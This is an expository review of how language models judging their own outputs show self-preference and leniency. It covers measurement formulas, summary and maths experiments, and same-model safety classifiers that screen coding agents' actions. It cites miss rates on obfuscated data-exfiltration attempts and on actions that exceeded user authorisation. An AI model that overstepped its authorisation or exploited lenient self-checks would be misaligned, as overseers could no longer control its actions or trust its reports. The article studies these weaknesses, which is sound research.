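# Self-preference and leniency when language models grade their own outputs

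## How a model comes to grade its own output, and what bias would mean

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers and researchers also use these models to grade text, and they call a model in that role a judge. The judge receives an output, usually with the request that prompted it and a list of criteria (a rubric), and returns a score or a verdict. Judges are cheap and fast enough to grade thousands of answers that people would not have time to read, so a large part of AI evaluation now uses them. Often the judge is the same model that wrote the answer. Many studies report that judges favour their own text, and several dispute how much of this is bias. Most of that dispute is about what a study compares with what, so definitions are especially important here.

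In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one output and returns a number, say from 0 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two outputs and picks the better one, and some studies extend this to ranking a longer list. Pairwise comparison is mainly used to collect preferences for training, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while pointwise scoring suits work that needs an absolute judgement, such as marking a student's solution. A judge may clearly prefer one of two answers when it compares them, yet give them nearly the same score when it grades them one at a time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls this the pairwise–pointwise gap. Safety checks are mostly pointwise because the judge has to decide whether a single answer is harmful before it goes out.

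### Where the writer and the judge are the same model

Benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, are the most familiar case. A research team picks a strong model as judge, and that model is also one of the models being compared. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) set this up on purpose in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then graded all eight answers to every question, including its own.

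A grader can also be part of the system it grades. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) re-sorted the results of search systems from a 2024 shared task using a model-based grader called Umbrela, then had Umbrela grade the re-sorted results. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but human assessors' labels put the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72. Re-sorting also improved the results according to the human labels, so the improvement was real, but Umbrela's scores were not a reliable measure of its size.

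Models also grade themselves during training. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models that reason about sound, the critic is a copy of the model being trained. It compares several of the model's lines of reasoning in pairs, scoring each 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Each line's average score becomes part of its reward. Since every candidate comes from the same model, a uniform bonus for its own text would cancel out, but the critic's mistakes about what good reasoning looks like would not. The bonus would not cancel out in the self-rewarding method in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), where the model scores its own response from 0 to 5 and then trains on responses tagged with those scores, so any inflated scores enter the training data.

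The practice is routine in software. OpenAI's coding agent Codex writes code and reviews proposed changes, and by October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, state that writer and reviewer are "the same underlying model with different tasks". When they tested the reviewer on known bugs, it consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. They suggest that the two sets of bugs differed in how hard they were to find. Self-preference would produce the same pattern, and the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

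Finally, a model may check an answer before a user sees it, or an action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that examines the coding agent's riskier actions and blocks those that go beyond what the user authorised. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's counterpart for Codex in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In both products the checker is the same model as the agent or a close relative, but it runs as a separate call with its own instructions. Anthropic also withholds from the checker everything the agent wrote about its own actions, so that the agent's justifications cannot sway the verdict.

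### Reasons for same-model checking

People are the obvious alternative, but they do this job poorly. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they probably stopped it less often than an engineer guarding a live database would. Still, users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work, so they may not be reading them closely.

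The other alternative is a small, cheap filter, but in OpenAI's tests for Auto-review, more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and working out what the user had intended. Using the strongest available model as the checker need not double the cost, because finding a fault in a proposed change to a program often takes only a few targeted checks, while writing a correct change takes a broad search. If the check is a follow-up question in the same conversation, the system can also reuse earlier computation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) mention this saving in *Self-Attribution Bias* but warn against that format.

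The argument from capability is strongest for encoded outputs, such as text in a cipher, which an ordinary filter cannot read. Suppose a user asks for an answer with every letter shifted an agreed number of places along the alphabet. A small filter trained on ordinary prose would receive strings that match nothing it screens for. The generator is better placed to read the answer because it has just encoded it, and the conversation probably contains the key. An equally capable model with access to the same conversation may be able to decode it too.

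Evidence from disguised commands partly supports this. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge what a command would do rather than how it looks, so if an agent writes a script that assembles a command, the classifier evaluates the assembled command. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, many of which were obfuscated. But a disguised command is not ciphertext, and the classifier must also judge whether the user consented to the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from real cases where the agent had overstepped, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

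This argument is a reason to use a capable grader, which need not be the model that wrote the text. If a strong model from another developer can decode the same text, the only remaining reasons to have the generator grade itself are cost and convenience. Whether those are sufficient depends on how biased the generator is when judging its own work.

### Leniency, self-preference and their relatives

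Leniency means that a judge scores outputs as better or safer than a reference does, whoever wrote them. The reference might be a panel of human raters, a suite of software tests, or an independent judge, meaning a grader that did not produce the output and shares little of the producer's training or errors. Self-preference is the narrower tendency of a judge to score its own outputs more favourably, relative to others', than their quality or safety warrants.

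A judge can show self-preference without leniency. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other judges did, but ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. Some of this was merit, since the panel as a whole placed Terra's answers second of eight, but Terra also ranked them 2.22 places higher than the other judges did. This suggests that Terra is a severe grader that is less severe with its own answers. The preference shows up in the ranks but not the scores because a rank does not depend on how generously a judge uses the scale.

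Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. It is a skill rather than a bias, since a model could recognise its own text and still grade it fairly. Family bias is favouritism towards models from the same developer or lineage. Because of it, a developer who avoids self-grading by using a sibling model may remove little of the bias.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. One computes it by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), reversing the sign and exponentiating. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured average log-probabilities of −0.69 for responses from a judge's own model family and −1.38 for responses from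 other families, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Text from its own family is thus much more predictable to a judge. This could explain self-preference, since *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) argues that judges favour low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it.

### A formula that separates the two

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) explains why two simple ways of measuring self-preference fail. The first, checking whether a judge scores its own outputs above everyone else's, fails because those outputs may be better. Awuni and colleagues found a similar problem with model families. By this measure, the Qwen models looked strongly biased towards their own family (0.160) and the Yi models not at all (−0.004), but these scores mostly reflected how good each family's answers were. When they compared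 different judges on the same family's answers, both families came out at 0.076.

The other shortcut is to compare the judge's scores for its own outputs with human scores for them. This mistakes general leniency for self-preference, and it can miss self-preference in a judge that is strict overall. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5-mini both wrote and graded statistical reports on sentencing, and its scores averaged 0.05 below those of human evaluators. So models are not always lenient towards their own work. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini would have graded another model's reports even more strictly.

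The remedy is to take both differences and subtract:

$$B = (J_{\text{own}} - R_{\text{own}}) - (J_{\text{others}} - R_{\text{others}})$$

Here J is the judge's average score and R the reference score, for the judge's own outputs and for others' outputs. For example, human raters might give a 6 to both the judge's output and another model's output on a ten-point risk scale, where higher means more dangerous, while the judge gives its own output a 2 and the other model's a 3. Then B = (2 − 6) − (3 − 6) = −4 − (−3) = −1. The judge understated the risk of its own output by four points, of which three are general leniency and one is specific to its own work. A negative B means self-preference on a risk scale, but on a quality scale a positive B does.

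B is a simplified form of the regression that Spiliopoulou and colleagues fit to their data. They model a judge's score as a constant, plus a slope β times the reference score, plus a bonus γ if the output is the judge's own, plus a bonus λ if it comes from a sibling model. Putting that into the definition of B gives

$$B = \gamma + (\beta - 1)(R_{\text{own}} - R_{\text{others}}) - \lambda p$$

where p is the share of the "others" that belong to the judge's own family. So B equals the self-preference term γ when no siblings are in the comparison and either the slope is 1 or the two sets of outputs are equally good. The worked example meets the second condition, since the raters gave both outputs a 6.

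Otherwise the error can be sizeable. Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate their method with a slope of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.25 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. If such a judge's own outputs merited 0.9 and the others' 0.5, B would be 0.17, which understates the bias by about a third. The reference can also introduce error. If judges like long answers more than human raters do, and a judge writes long answers, that difference will show up in B as self-preference.

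### Why an error towards "safe" is worse in a safety check

General leniency does no harm in a ranking of essays, because adding three points to every essay leaves the order the same. Self-preference can move the grader's own essay up a few places, which is unfair to the other writers but usually not a serious problem.

A safety check compares a score with a threshold, so leniency no longer cancels. Suppose the system in the worked example blocks anything with a risk score of 5 or more. Both outputs deserve a 6, but both pass because three points of leniency bring their scores below the threshold. The extra point of self-preference doesn't change the result. With the threshold at 3, the system would block the other model's output but pass the judge's own because of that extra point. A judge that calls everything safe is useless as a safeguard, even if its B is 0.

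The most important figure for a check is the miss rate, the share of harmful outputs that the judge passes as safe. It trades off against false alarms. The fast first stage of Anthropic's classifier missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's wishes, and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. After a false alarm there, the agent has to make one more attempt, while a miss may mean a deleted branch or a leaked credential. Code review has the opposite priorities. OpenAI chose to let its reviewer overlook more bugs because engineers stop reading a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Miss rates also depend on the test set. Anthropic later reported a fall from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks, but cautioned against taking 7% as the rate on real traffic.

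### Four designs and what each holds fixed

Most of the evidence on self-preference comes from four kinds of experiment.

- In an unlabelled comparison, the judge grades outputs from several models without being told who wrote them. This holds the stated authorship fixed (there is none), so any preference has to come from the text itself. Quality can still vary, unless researchers compare how different judges treat the same answer.
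- Comparison with a correct answer or an outside rating holds quality fixed, or subtracts it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" judgement from the judge's score. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a model of similar ability.
- Changing the author label holds the text fixed and varies only the stated author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, presented the same set of story elements to a judge either as its own selection or as another language model's, and named no model, which keeps reputation out of it.
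- Changing the position in the conversation also holds the text fixed, but moves it from the user's message into the model's own turn, so that authorship is implied rather than stated. Khullar and colleagues use this design to look for self-attribution bias, a more favourable rating of the same action when it appears to be the model's own. They also vary whether the judge really generated the action (on-policy) or the experimenters supplied it from another source (off-policy).

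## Comparisons in which the judge is not told who wrote what

Researchers first noticed self-preference while building benchmarks that used a language model as the judge. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) suspected that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. The models they tested are now several generations old, but much of the later work builds on their experiments or disputes them.

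### Judging news summaries

The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two standard collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include a human-written summary of every article. An XSUM summary is a single sentence, while a CNN/DailyMail summary is a few short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 each summarised the articles. They standardised punctuation and capitalisation so that formatting would not reveal the author, then used the same three models as judges.

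In the pairwise test, a judge saw an article and two unlabelled summaries, its own and one from another model or a person. The researchers asked either which summary it preferred or which it had written, and it answered "1" or "2". They recorded the probability the judge gave to each answer and averaged over both orders of the summaries. A score of 0.5 means the judge showed no preference for its own text on the first question, or no ability to recognise it on the second.

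GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference, scoring 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail, and it picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 on XSUM but 0.43 on CNN/DailyMail, where it slightly favoured other authors. Llama 2's score of 0.51 on both datasets mostly reflects the order of the summaries rather than impartiality. A judge that always picks the first text scores exactly 0.5 when the two orders are averaged, and Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the summaries swapped places, against 58% for GPT-3.5 and 25% for GPT-4.

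Order effects are also common in somewhat newer models. In the panel that Awuni and colleagues studied, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two texts switched order. Random guessing cannot explain a rate that high. If a judge picks a given text with probability p in each order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

The bias was much smaller when judges rated one summary at a time from 1 to 5. GPT-4 had a pairwise self-preference score of 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail, but its individual ratings imply that it scored its own summaries only about 7% to 16% higher than those from other sources. Judges also found it harder to recognize their own summaries. When shown a single summary, GPT-4 nearly always denied having written it, even when it had, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 usually said they had written it, even when they hadn't. Safety checks mostly look at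 one output at a time, so the pairwise figures probably overstate the bias in those checks.

GPT-4 might prefer its own summaries because they are better. For the final version of the paper, Panickssery and colleagues collected 900 comparisons from human annotators, who preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries more strongly than the annotators did, so the researchers concluded that its preference was out of proportion to the difference in quality. This is suggestive, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because people disagree with one another, which pulls the human win rates towards 50%. A consistent judge would pick the slightly better summary nearly every time, so it could prefer its own summaries well over 57% of the time without any bias towards itself.

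### Training a judge to recognise itself

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether recognizing their own summaries causes models to prefer them. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further on a small set of examples) to identify which of two summaries was their own, then measured preference again. The table gives some of the average pairwise scores.

| Judge and extra training | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN recognition | CNN preference |
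|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, none | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5, 500 XSUM recognition examples | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5, 500 CNN recognition examples | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3.5, picking the longer CNN summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2, none | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2, 500 XSUM recognition examples | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the effect of training GPT-3.5 on one collection carried over to the other. The researchers also checked whether the training had improved the models' summaries, which would have given the judges a good reason to prefer them. Judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training.

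As a further control, the researchers trained the same models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as the others, which the researchers took as a sign that fine-tuning had not introduced a confounder. But all the tasks use similar prompts and require the answer "1" or "2", so a model trained to choose by one rule may keep applying it whatever the question is, which could also produce this relationship. GPT-3.5 seems to have done this after learning to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary. It gave its own summary a probability of only 0.17 when asked which one it had written and 0.19 when asked which one it preferred, presumably because its own was usually shorter. Its low self-preference was therefore probably not caused by a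 failure to recognise its own summaries.

The one-at-a-time ratings are better evidence that recognition causes preference, since a rule for choosing between two summaries cannot carry over directly to rating one. Before training, GPT-3.5 rated its own XSUM summaries about 12% higher than human ones. After training on 500 XSUM recognition examples, it rated them about three times as high. But training on readability also widened the gap, to about 60%, and Llama 2's ratings barely changed. So there is some evidence that recognition can cause preference, but it comes mostly from one model. The first version of the paper describes the experiments as evidence for the causal hypothesis "without fully validating it".

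In April 2024, in a forum discussion of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a commenter called jimrandomh suggested how a model could favor its own outputs without recognizing them. A model grading a multiple-choice answer in effect answers the question itself and checks whether the two answers match. Two copies of one model agree more often than two different models do, including when they are wrong, so a grader will pass its copy's answer more often. The fine-tuning results do not rule this out, because even if training can create a preference in GPT-3.5, correlated judgement could still explain the preference that GPT-4 showed without any training.

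The researchers also showed the judge a source label after each summary, either correct or with the two names swapped. On XSUM, which has one-sentence summaries, GPT-4's preference for the summary it had written fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, so it favoured the other summary when that one carried its name. GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail the swap hardly affected GPT-4 (0.94 and 0.89), and it made no real difference to Llama 2 on either collection. Information about authorship can therefore reverse a judge's preference, at least on one-sentence summaries, but this does not show that GPT-4 works out the author when there are no labels. The labels also named the models, so GPT-4 may partly have been responding to their reputations, a possibility that some later label experiments exclude.

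### Preference for familiar text

Wataoka and colleagues, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared judges with people directly. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Eight of the models in that collection served as judges. For each judge, they took the pairs that included its own answer and calculated

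$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people picked own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people picked other})$$

The score is the judge's rate of agreement with voters when they favoured its answer, minus its rate of agreement when they favoured the other one. It is 0 if the two rates are equal and 1 if the judge always picks its own answer. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed in 94.5% of them. They preferred the other answer in 278, and GPT-4 agreed in only 42.5%. The difference, 0.520, was the highest of the eight models. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, two early open models, also had clearly positive scores. Most of the rest were near zero, and three were negative, so those models undervalued their own answers.

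GPT-4's score of 0.520 is weak evidence of bias on its own, because a fair judge that writes well could get the same score. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better in 95 pairs out of 100, and that the voters and the judge each get one pair in ten wrong, independently of each other. The voters would pick GPT-4's answer 86 times, and the judge would agree in 77 of those cases, or 90%. They would pick the other answer 14 times, and the judge would agree in only 5, or 36%, because most of those 14 votes are mistakes. The bias score would be 0.54 with no self-preference at all. The voters in the real data favoured GPT-4's answer 88% of the time, close to the 86% in this example.

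The study's perplexity analysis is more informative. A judge that favours low-perplexity text from any author will favour its own without needing to recognise it. To test this, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose each answer. Four of the six models they could test favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For those four, the preference was about as strong in pairs without the judge's own answer as in pairs with it. The researchers concluded that judges favour text that is familiar to them, meaning text with low perplexity, and that authorship matters only because a model's own text is familiar.

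GPT-4 was not among those six because the researchers could not obtain its perplexity values. It had the largest bias score of any judge, so the familiarity explanation is untested where the bias was strongest. The researchers also added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which likewise favoured familiar text more than people did, but the collection had no votes on those models' own answers.

One of their examples suggests a different explanation for GPT-4. A user asked for a list of "the blue items" without saying which items. GPT-3.5 listed some blue things, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings. People preferred the direct list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. The same tendency probably led GPT-4 to add the disclaimer when writing and to favor it when judging. This resembles jimrandomh's point about correlated answers, but concerns style instead of facts.

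### Telling recognition from familiarity

Explanations based on recognition and familiarity usually predict the same result, because a judge's own text is normally also the text it finds most predictable. Separating them requires text by another author that is just as predictable to the judge. If familiarity explains the whole preference, that text should get the same bonus as the judge's own. If recognition also matters, the judge should still favor its own text, and more strongly when it can tell that it wrote it.

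A judge may recognise its own text by how predictable it finds it. It would then mistake another author's equally predictable text for its own, and explanations based on self-recognition and on predictability would predict the same bonus. It therefore helps to ask the judge which texts it thinks it wrote, as well as to measure perplexity.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also found that self-preference is related to a judge's ability to identify its own outputs. This link does not establish whether recognition or predictability causes the preference, since the outputs a judge recognises may also be the ones it finds most predictable.

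Awuni and colleagues estimated how much of family bias familiarity explains. They did not measure self-preference, because no model in their panel graded its own text. Once they accounted for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61% but remained statistically significant. They present the 61% as a description and not as the share of the bias that familiarity causes. This seems right, since predictable text may also share a family's habits of reasoning or layout.

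Changing the words of a text gives less clear evidence. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference. Synonyms make a text harder to recognise, but they probably also make it less predictable, so either change could explain the reduction. Self-preference came back when the researchers removed more of the stylistic differences between the answers. They suggest that a judge can also recognise its own answer by its meaning. Correlated judgement could equally explain this result, because a judge still agrees with the content of its own answer after someone has rewritten the prose.

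There is also evidence against correlated judgement. When Chae and colleagues had judges rate selections of story elements, which contain no prose by the model, self-preference disappeared in the blind test. A judge that favours whatever it would have chosen should have rated its own selections higher. Perhaps correlated judgement matters more on tasks that have a right answer.

### How much judges differ

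Self-preference varies so widely between language models that a single figure for it would be misleading. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, had ten models answer 500 prompts from Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and then judge the answers in pairs, making 450,000 judgements. They turned each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, a chess system in which a win raises a player's rating, by more if the opponent was stronger. Then they compared the rating each judge gave itself with the average rating it got from the other nine. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the others did, while GLM-4-Flash, a small model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, rated itself 90% higher. On a second set of 100 prompts, the range was narrower, from −21% to +56%.

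Elo ratings have no natural zero, so these percentages depend on the rating at which every model starts. The direction of each judge's bias is therefore more meaningful than its size. Subtracting a fixed amount, such as ten per cent, from every model's rating of itself would not work, because it would move GPT-4o's rating in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues instead use the disagreement between judges to correct their ratings.

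Judges that also read images differ less in whether they favor or disfavor their own outputs. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve such models write captions for 4,500 images and score every caption, with and without human-written captions for reference, which produced 1.29 million scores. They put the scores on a common scale to adjust for some judges being more severe than others. Then they measured how many standard deviations each model's score for its own captions was above the average from all twelve judges.

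All twelve models scored above zero in both settings. With reference captions, InternVL2.5-8B scored highest at 3.02, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o scored lowest at 0.49 and 0.55. The maximum with twelve judges is about 3.3, so almost no other judge rated InternVL2.5's captions as highly as it did. The inflation may still have been small, because a small inflation produces a high score when the other eleven judges agree closely. The score also depends on which other judges are on the panel. Leaving out one judge that rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions especially low nearly doubled Qwen2.5-VL's score, to 0.93.

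GPT-4o undervalued its own answers on Arena Hard but slightly overvalued its own captions. Although the two studies use different measures, the contrast suggests that developers should not assume a judge's bias on one task will hold on another.

A model that makes the same mistake when writing and grading can look like it is showing self-preference. In one caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro described pieces of wood in a picture as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not there. Most judges gave this caption less than their usual score, but Gemini gave it full marks. It may have recognised its own sentence or found it familiar. A simpler explanation is that a model that mistakes the wood for beehives when writing will probably do so again when grading. This third possibility is the most worrying for a safety check, because neither hiding the author nor rewriting the text would remove the mistake.

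Newer models still show self-preference. Pombal and colleagues tested twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on a coding benchmark most were more likely to pass their own failed outputs than those of unrelated models. They also found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than when judges scored each output separately, the same pattern seen with GPT-4's news summaries two years earlier. To save money, they ran the pairwise test only on models with downloadable weights, so it is less certain that GPT-5 or Claude has the same gap.

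### When the judge is also the better writer

An unlabelled comparison alone cannot show whether a model's preference for its own text is deserved, because the text may be better. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that quality cannot explain everything, because the self-preference scores of any two of their models add up to more than 1. If both judges were responding only to the same quality, and GPT-4 preferred its own summary to a rival's with probability 0.7, the rival should prefer its own with probability 0.3. A total above 1 means that on some articles both judges favour their own summaries.

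Two judges' self-preference scores adding up to more than 1 is evidence of bias only if both judges respond to the text. Llama 2 mostly responded to the order of the summaries, so it scored about 0.5 against every other source. If GPT-4 scores 0.7 against Llama 2 because its summaries really are better, the total is 1.2 even though neither judge is biased toward its own summaries.

Zhang and Koyama and their colleagues compared several judges on the same author's text, which controls for differences in quality that the judges agree on. But a judge whose standards differ from the others', and may be better, would still look biased if its own writing met those standards.

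*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeats the 2024 summary experiments with a stricter control. The researchers used GPT-5 to find cases where GPT-4's summary was worse than the alternative, and GPT-4 still chose its own about half the time. They then replaced GPT-4's summary with one from another model that was also worse than the alternative. GPT-4 chose the replacement more often than it had chosen its own summary, by 18 percentage points on CNN/DailyMail and 23 on XSUM, and GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. The samples are small, 59 and 104 summaries for GPT-4, and they depend on GPT-5's judgments of summary quality. Still, the results suggest that GPT-4 often picked its own poor summaries because it was bad at recognizing poor summaries, regardless of which model wrote them.

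## Comparisons against a correct answer or an outside rating

To judge whether a model is right to prefer its own answer, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from that model. They can check the answer to a maths problem or run a program, but on open-ended tasks they have to rely on ratings from people or other models. If the model picks its own answer when that answer is worse by the outside measure, it has made a mistake. It is harder to determine whether the cause was self-preference or, as with GPT-4 and its poor summaries, an inability to tell good answers from bad.

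### Questions with a correct answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used the 500 maths problems in MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and a set of short programming exercises. Eleven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each judged their own answers against those of seven other models, which ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The judge could pick either answer or call a tie. It saw every pair in both orders, and if it picked a different answer each time, the result counted as a tie.

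The researchers then kept only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct. They call it legitimate self-preference when the judge picks its own correct answer, and harmful self-preference when it picks its own wrong one. Each has its own measure:

$$\text{Legitimate share} = \frac{\text{judge picks its own answer, which is correct}}{\text{judge picks its own answer}}$$

$$\text{Harmful rate} = \frac{\text{judge picks its own answer, which is wrong}}{\text{judge's own answer is wrong and the other is correct}}$$

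Better models preferred their own answers more often, and those preferences were usually correct. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 97%. But its harmful rate was 86%, meaning that it chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Both figures can be high because a strong model is seldom wrong on a question that a weaker one gets right. Suppose that on each of 100 questions exactly one of the two answers is correct, and that the judge's own answer is the correct one on 95. If the judge picks its own answer on 93 of those 95 and on 4 of the other 5, its legitimate share is 93 out of 97, or 96%, and its harmful rate is 4 out of 5, or 80%.

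Chen and colleagues define harmful self-preference so that it can only occur on questions the judge itself answered wrongly. Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts were 92% accurate over all the maths questions with one correct answer, but mostly wrong on the questions it had failed. Whatever led the model to a wrong answer probably also made the right one look wrong. A self-check is meant to catch bad outputs, but a model judges worst on the questions where it produces them, and a high average accuracy can hide this.

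The 86% figure is unreliable. It averages the rates against seven opponents, and five of those rates were exactly 100%, which suggests that each came from only a few questions. The rate against GPT-4o was 53%. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated the experiment, averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts, and reported a figure of 54% from only 20 cases.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that harmful rates rise with ability. On maths, the rise comes mostly from the Qwen models, whose rate went from about 57% in the three smallest to 86% in the largest. The four Llama models stayed between 30% and 39% whatever their size. On MMLU, though, the Llama models' rate also rose, from 30% to 73%. Some of the rise may be because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder, and so harder to judge.

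### Gold judgements from other models

Most of the text that people ask models to grade has no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* replaces the key with the votes of three models that are not under test: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers call these votes gold judgements. They suppose that a judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the difference in quality between the two answers, b is the judge's bias towards itself, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick that answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score (for "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is the average gap between the two:

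$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

This measure of self-preference is the win rate the judge gives itself minus the win rate the gold judges give it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, while the gold judges gave it 54.5%, so by their standard it slightly undervalued its own answers. Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, and a comparison with that figure alone would have suggested mild self-preference.

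General leniency cannot inflate this score, because in a pairwise comparison every win for one answer is a loss for the other. However, poor judging can inflate it. A judge that votes at random picks its own answer half the time, so its DBG score is 50% minus the win rate its answers deserve. That is zero against an equal opponent, but nearly 50% against a far better one.

This matters for the main result, that small models are much more biased than large ones. The researchers paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B on 500 everyday requests from the AlpacaEval collection. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7%, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1%. But the small model would also score 41.7% by voting at random if its answers deserved to win about 8% of the time, which is quite plausible against an opponent 140 times its size.

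The researchers also tried two ways of making the competing answers more alike. In the first, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same style. An "attractive" style lowered the score of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B (which was not trained as an assistant) from 18.7% to 7.2%, and a humorous one lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4% to 5.9%. This fits the blind test by Chae and colleagues, in which self-preference disappeared when the material contained none of the model's own prose. However, a strong model that rewrites a weak model's answer may also fix some of its faults. That would narrow the gap in quality, and a judge that chooses partly at random would then get a lower score without being less biased. The researchers compared numerical representations of the texts to check that the rewriting kept the meaning, but this comparison would probably not detect a corrected mistake.

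In the second test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The models' scores against each other fell from 10.5% to 2.1% and from 2.1% to 1.1%. This is an improvement for a benchmark but may not be for a safety check, because two models that learned from the same data may also share blind spots, which would make their agreement worth less.

The gold judgements are the weakest part of the method. On 100 requests, human annotators gave Llama-3.1-70B a win rate of 63% against a smaller model from the same family, and the gold judges gave it 66%. These totals were close largely because errors in both directions cancelled out. The annotators and gold judges agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs, compared with about 54 expected by chance. The remaining three-point gap is still larger than many of the DBG scores for large models, so a score of 2% could easily come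 from the gold judges' own preferences.

The gold judges may also share those preferences with the judge under test. If every model rates long, well-organised answers higher than people do, subtracting the gold score removes part of the bias the researchers want to measure. By the figures in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pairs of the three gold models agree at 0.60 to 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on 74 of 100 pairs comes to about 0.43 on the same scale. The comparison is rough, since the two figures come from different samples and people disagree with one another, but it suggests that the models share some preferences.

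### Another model's wrong answer as a control

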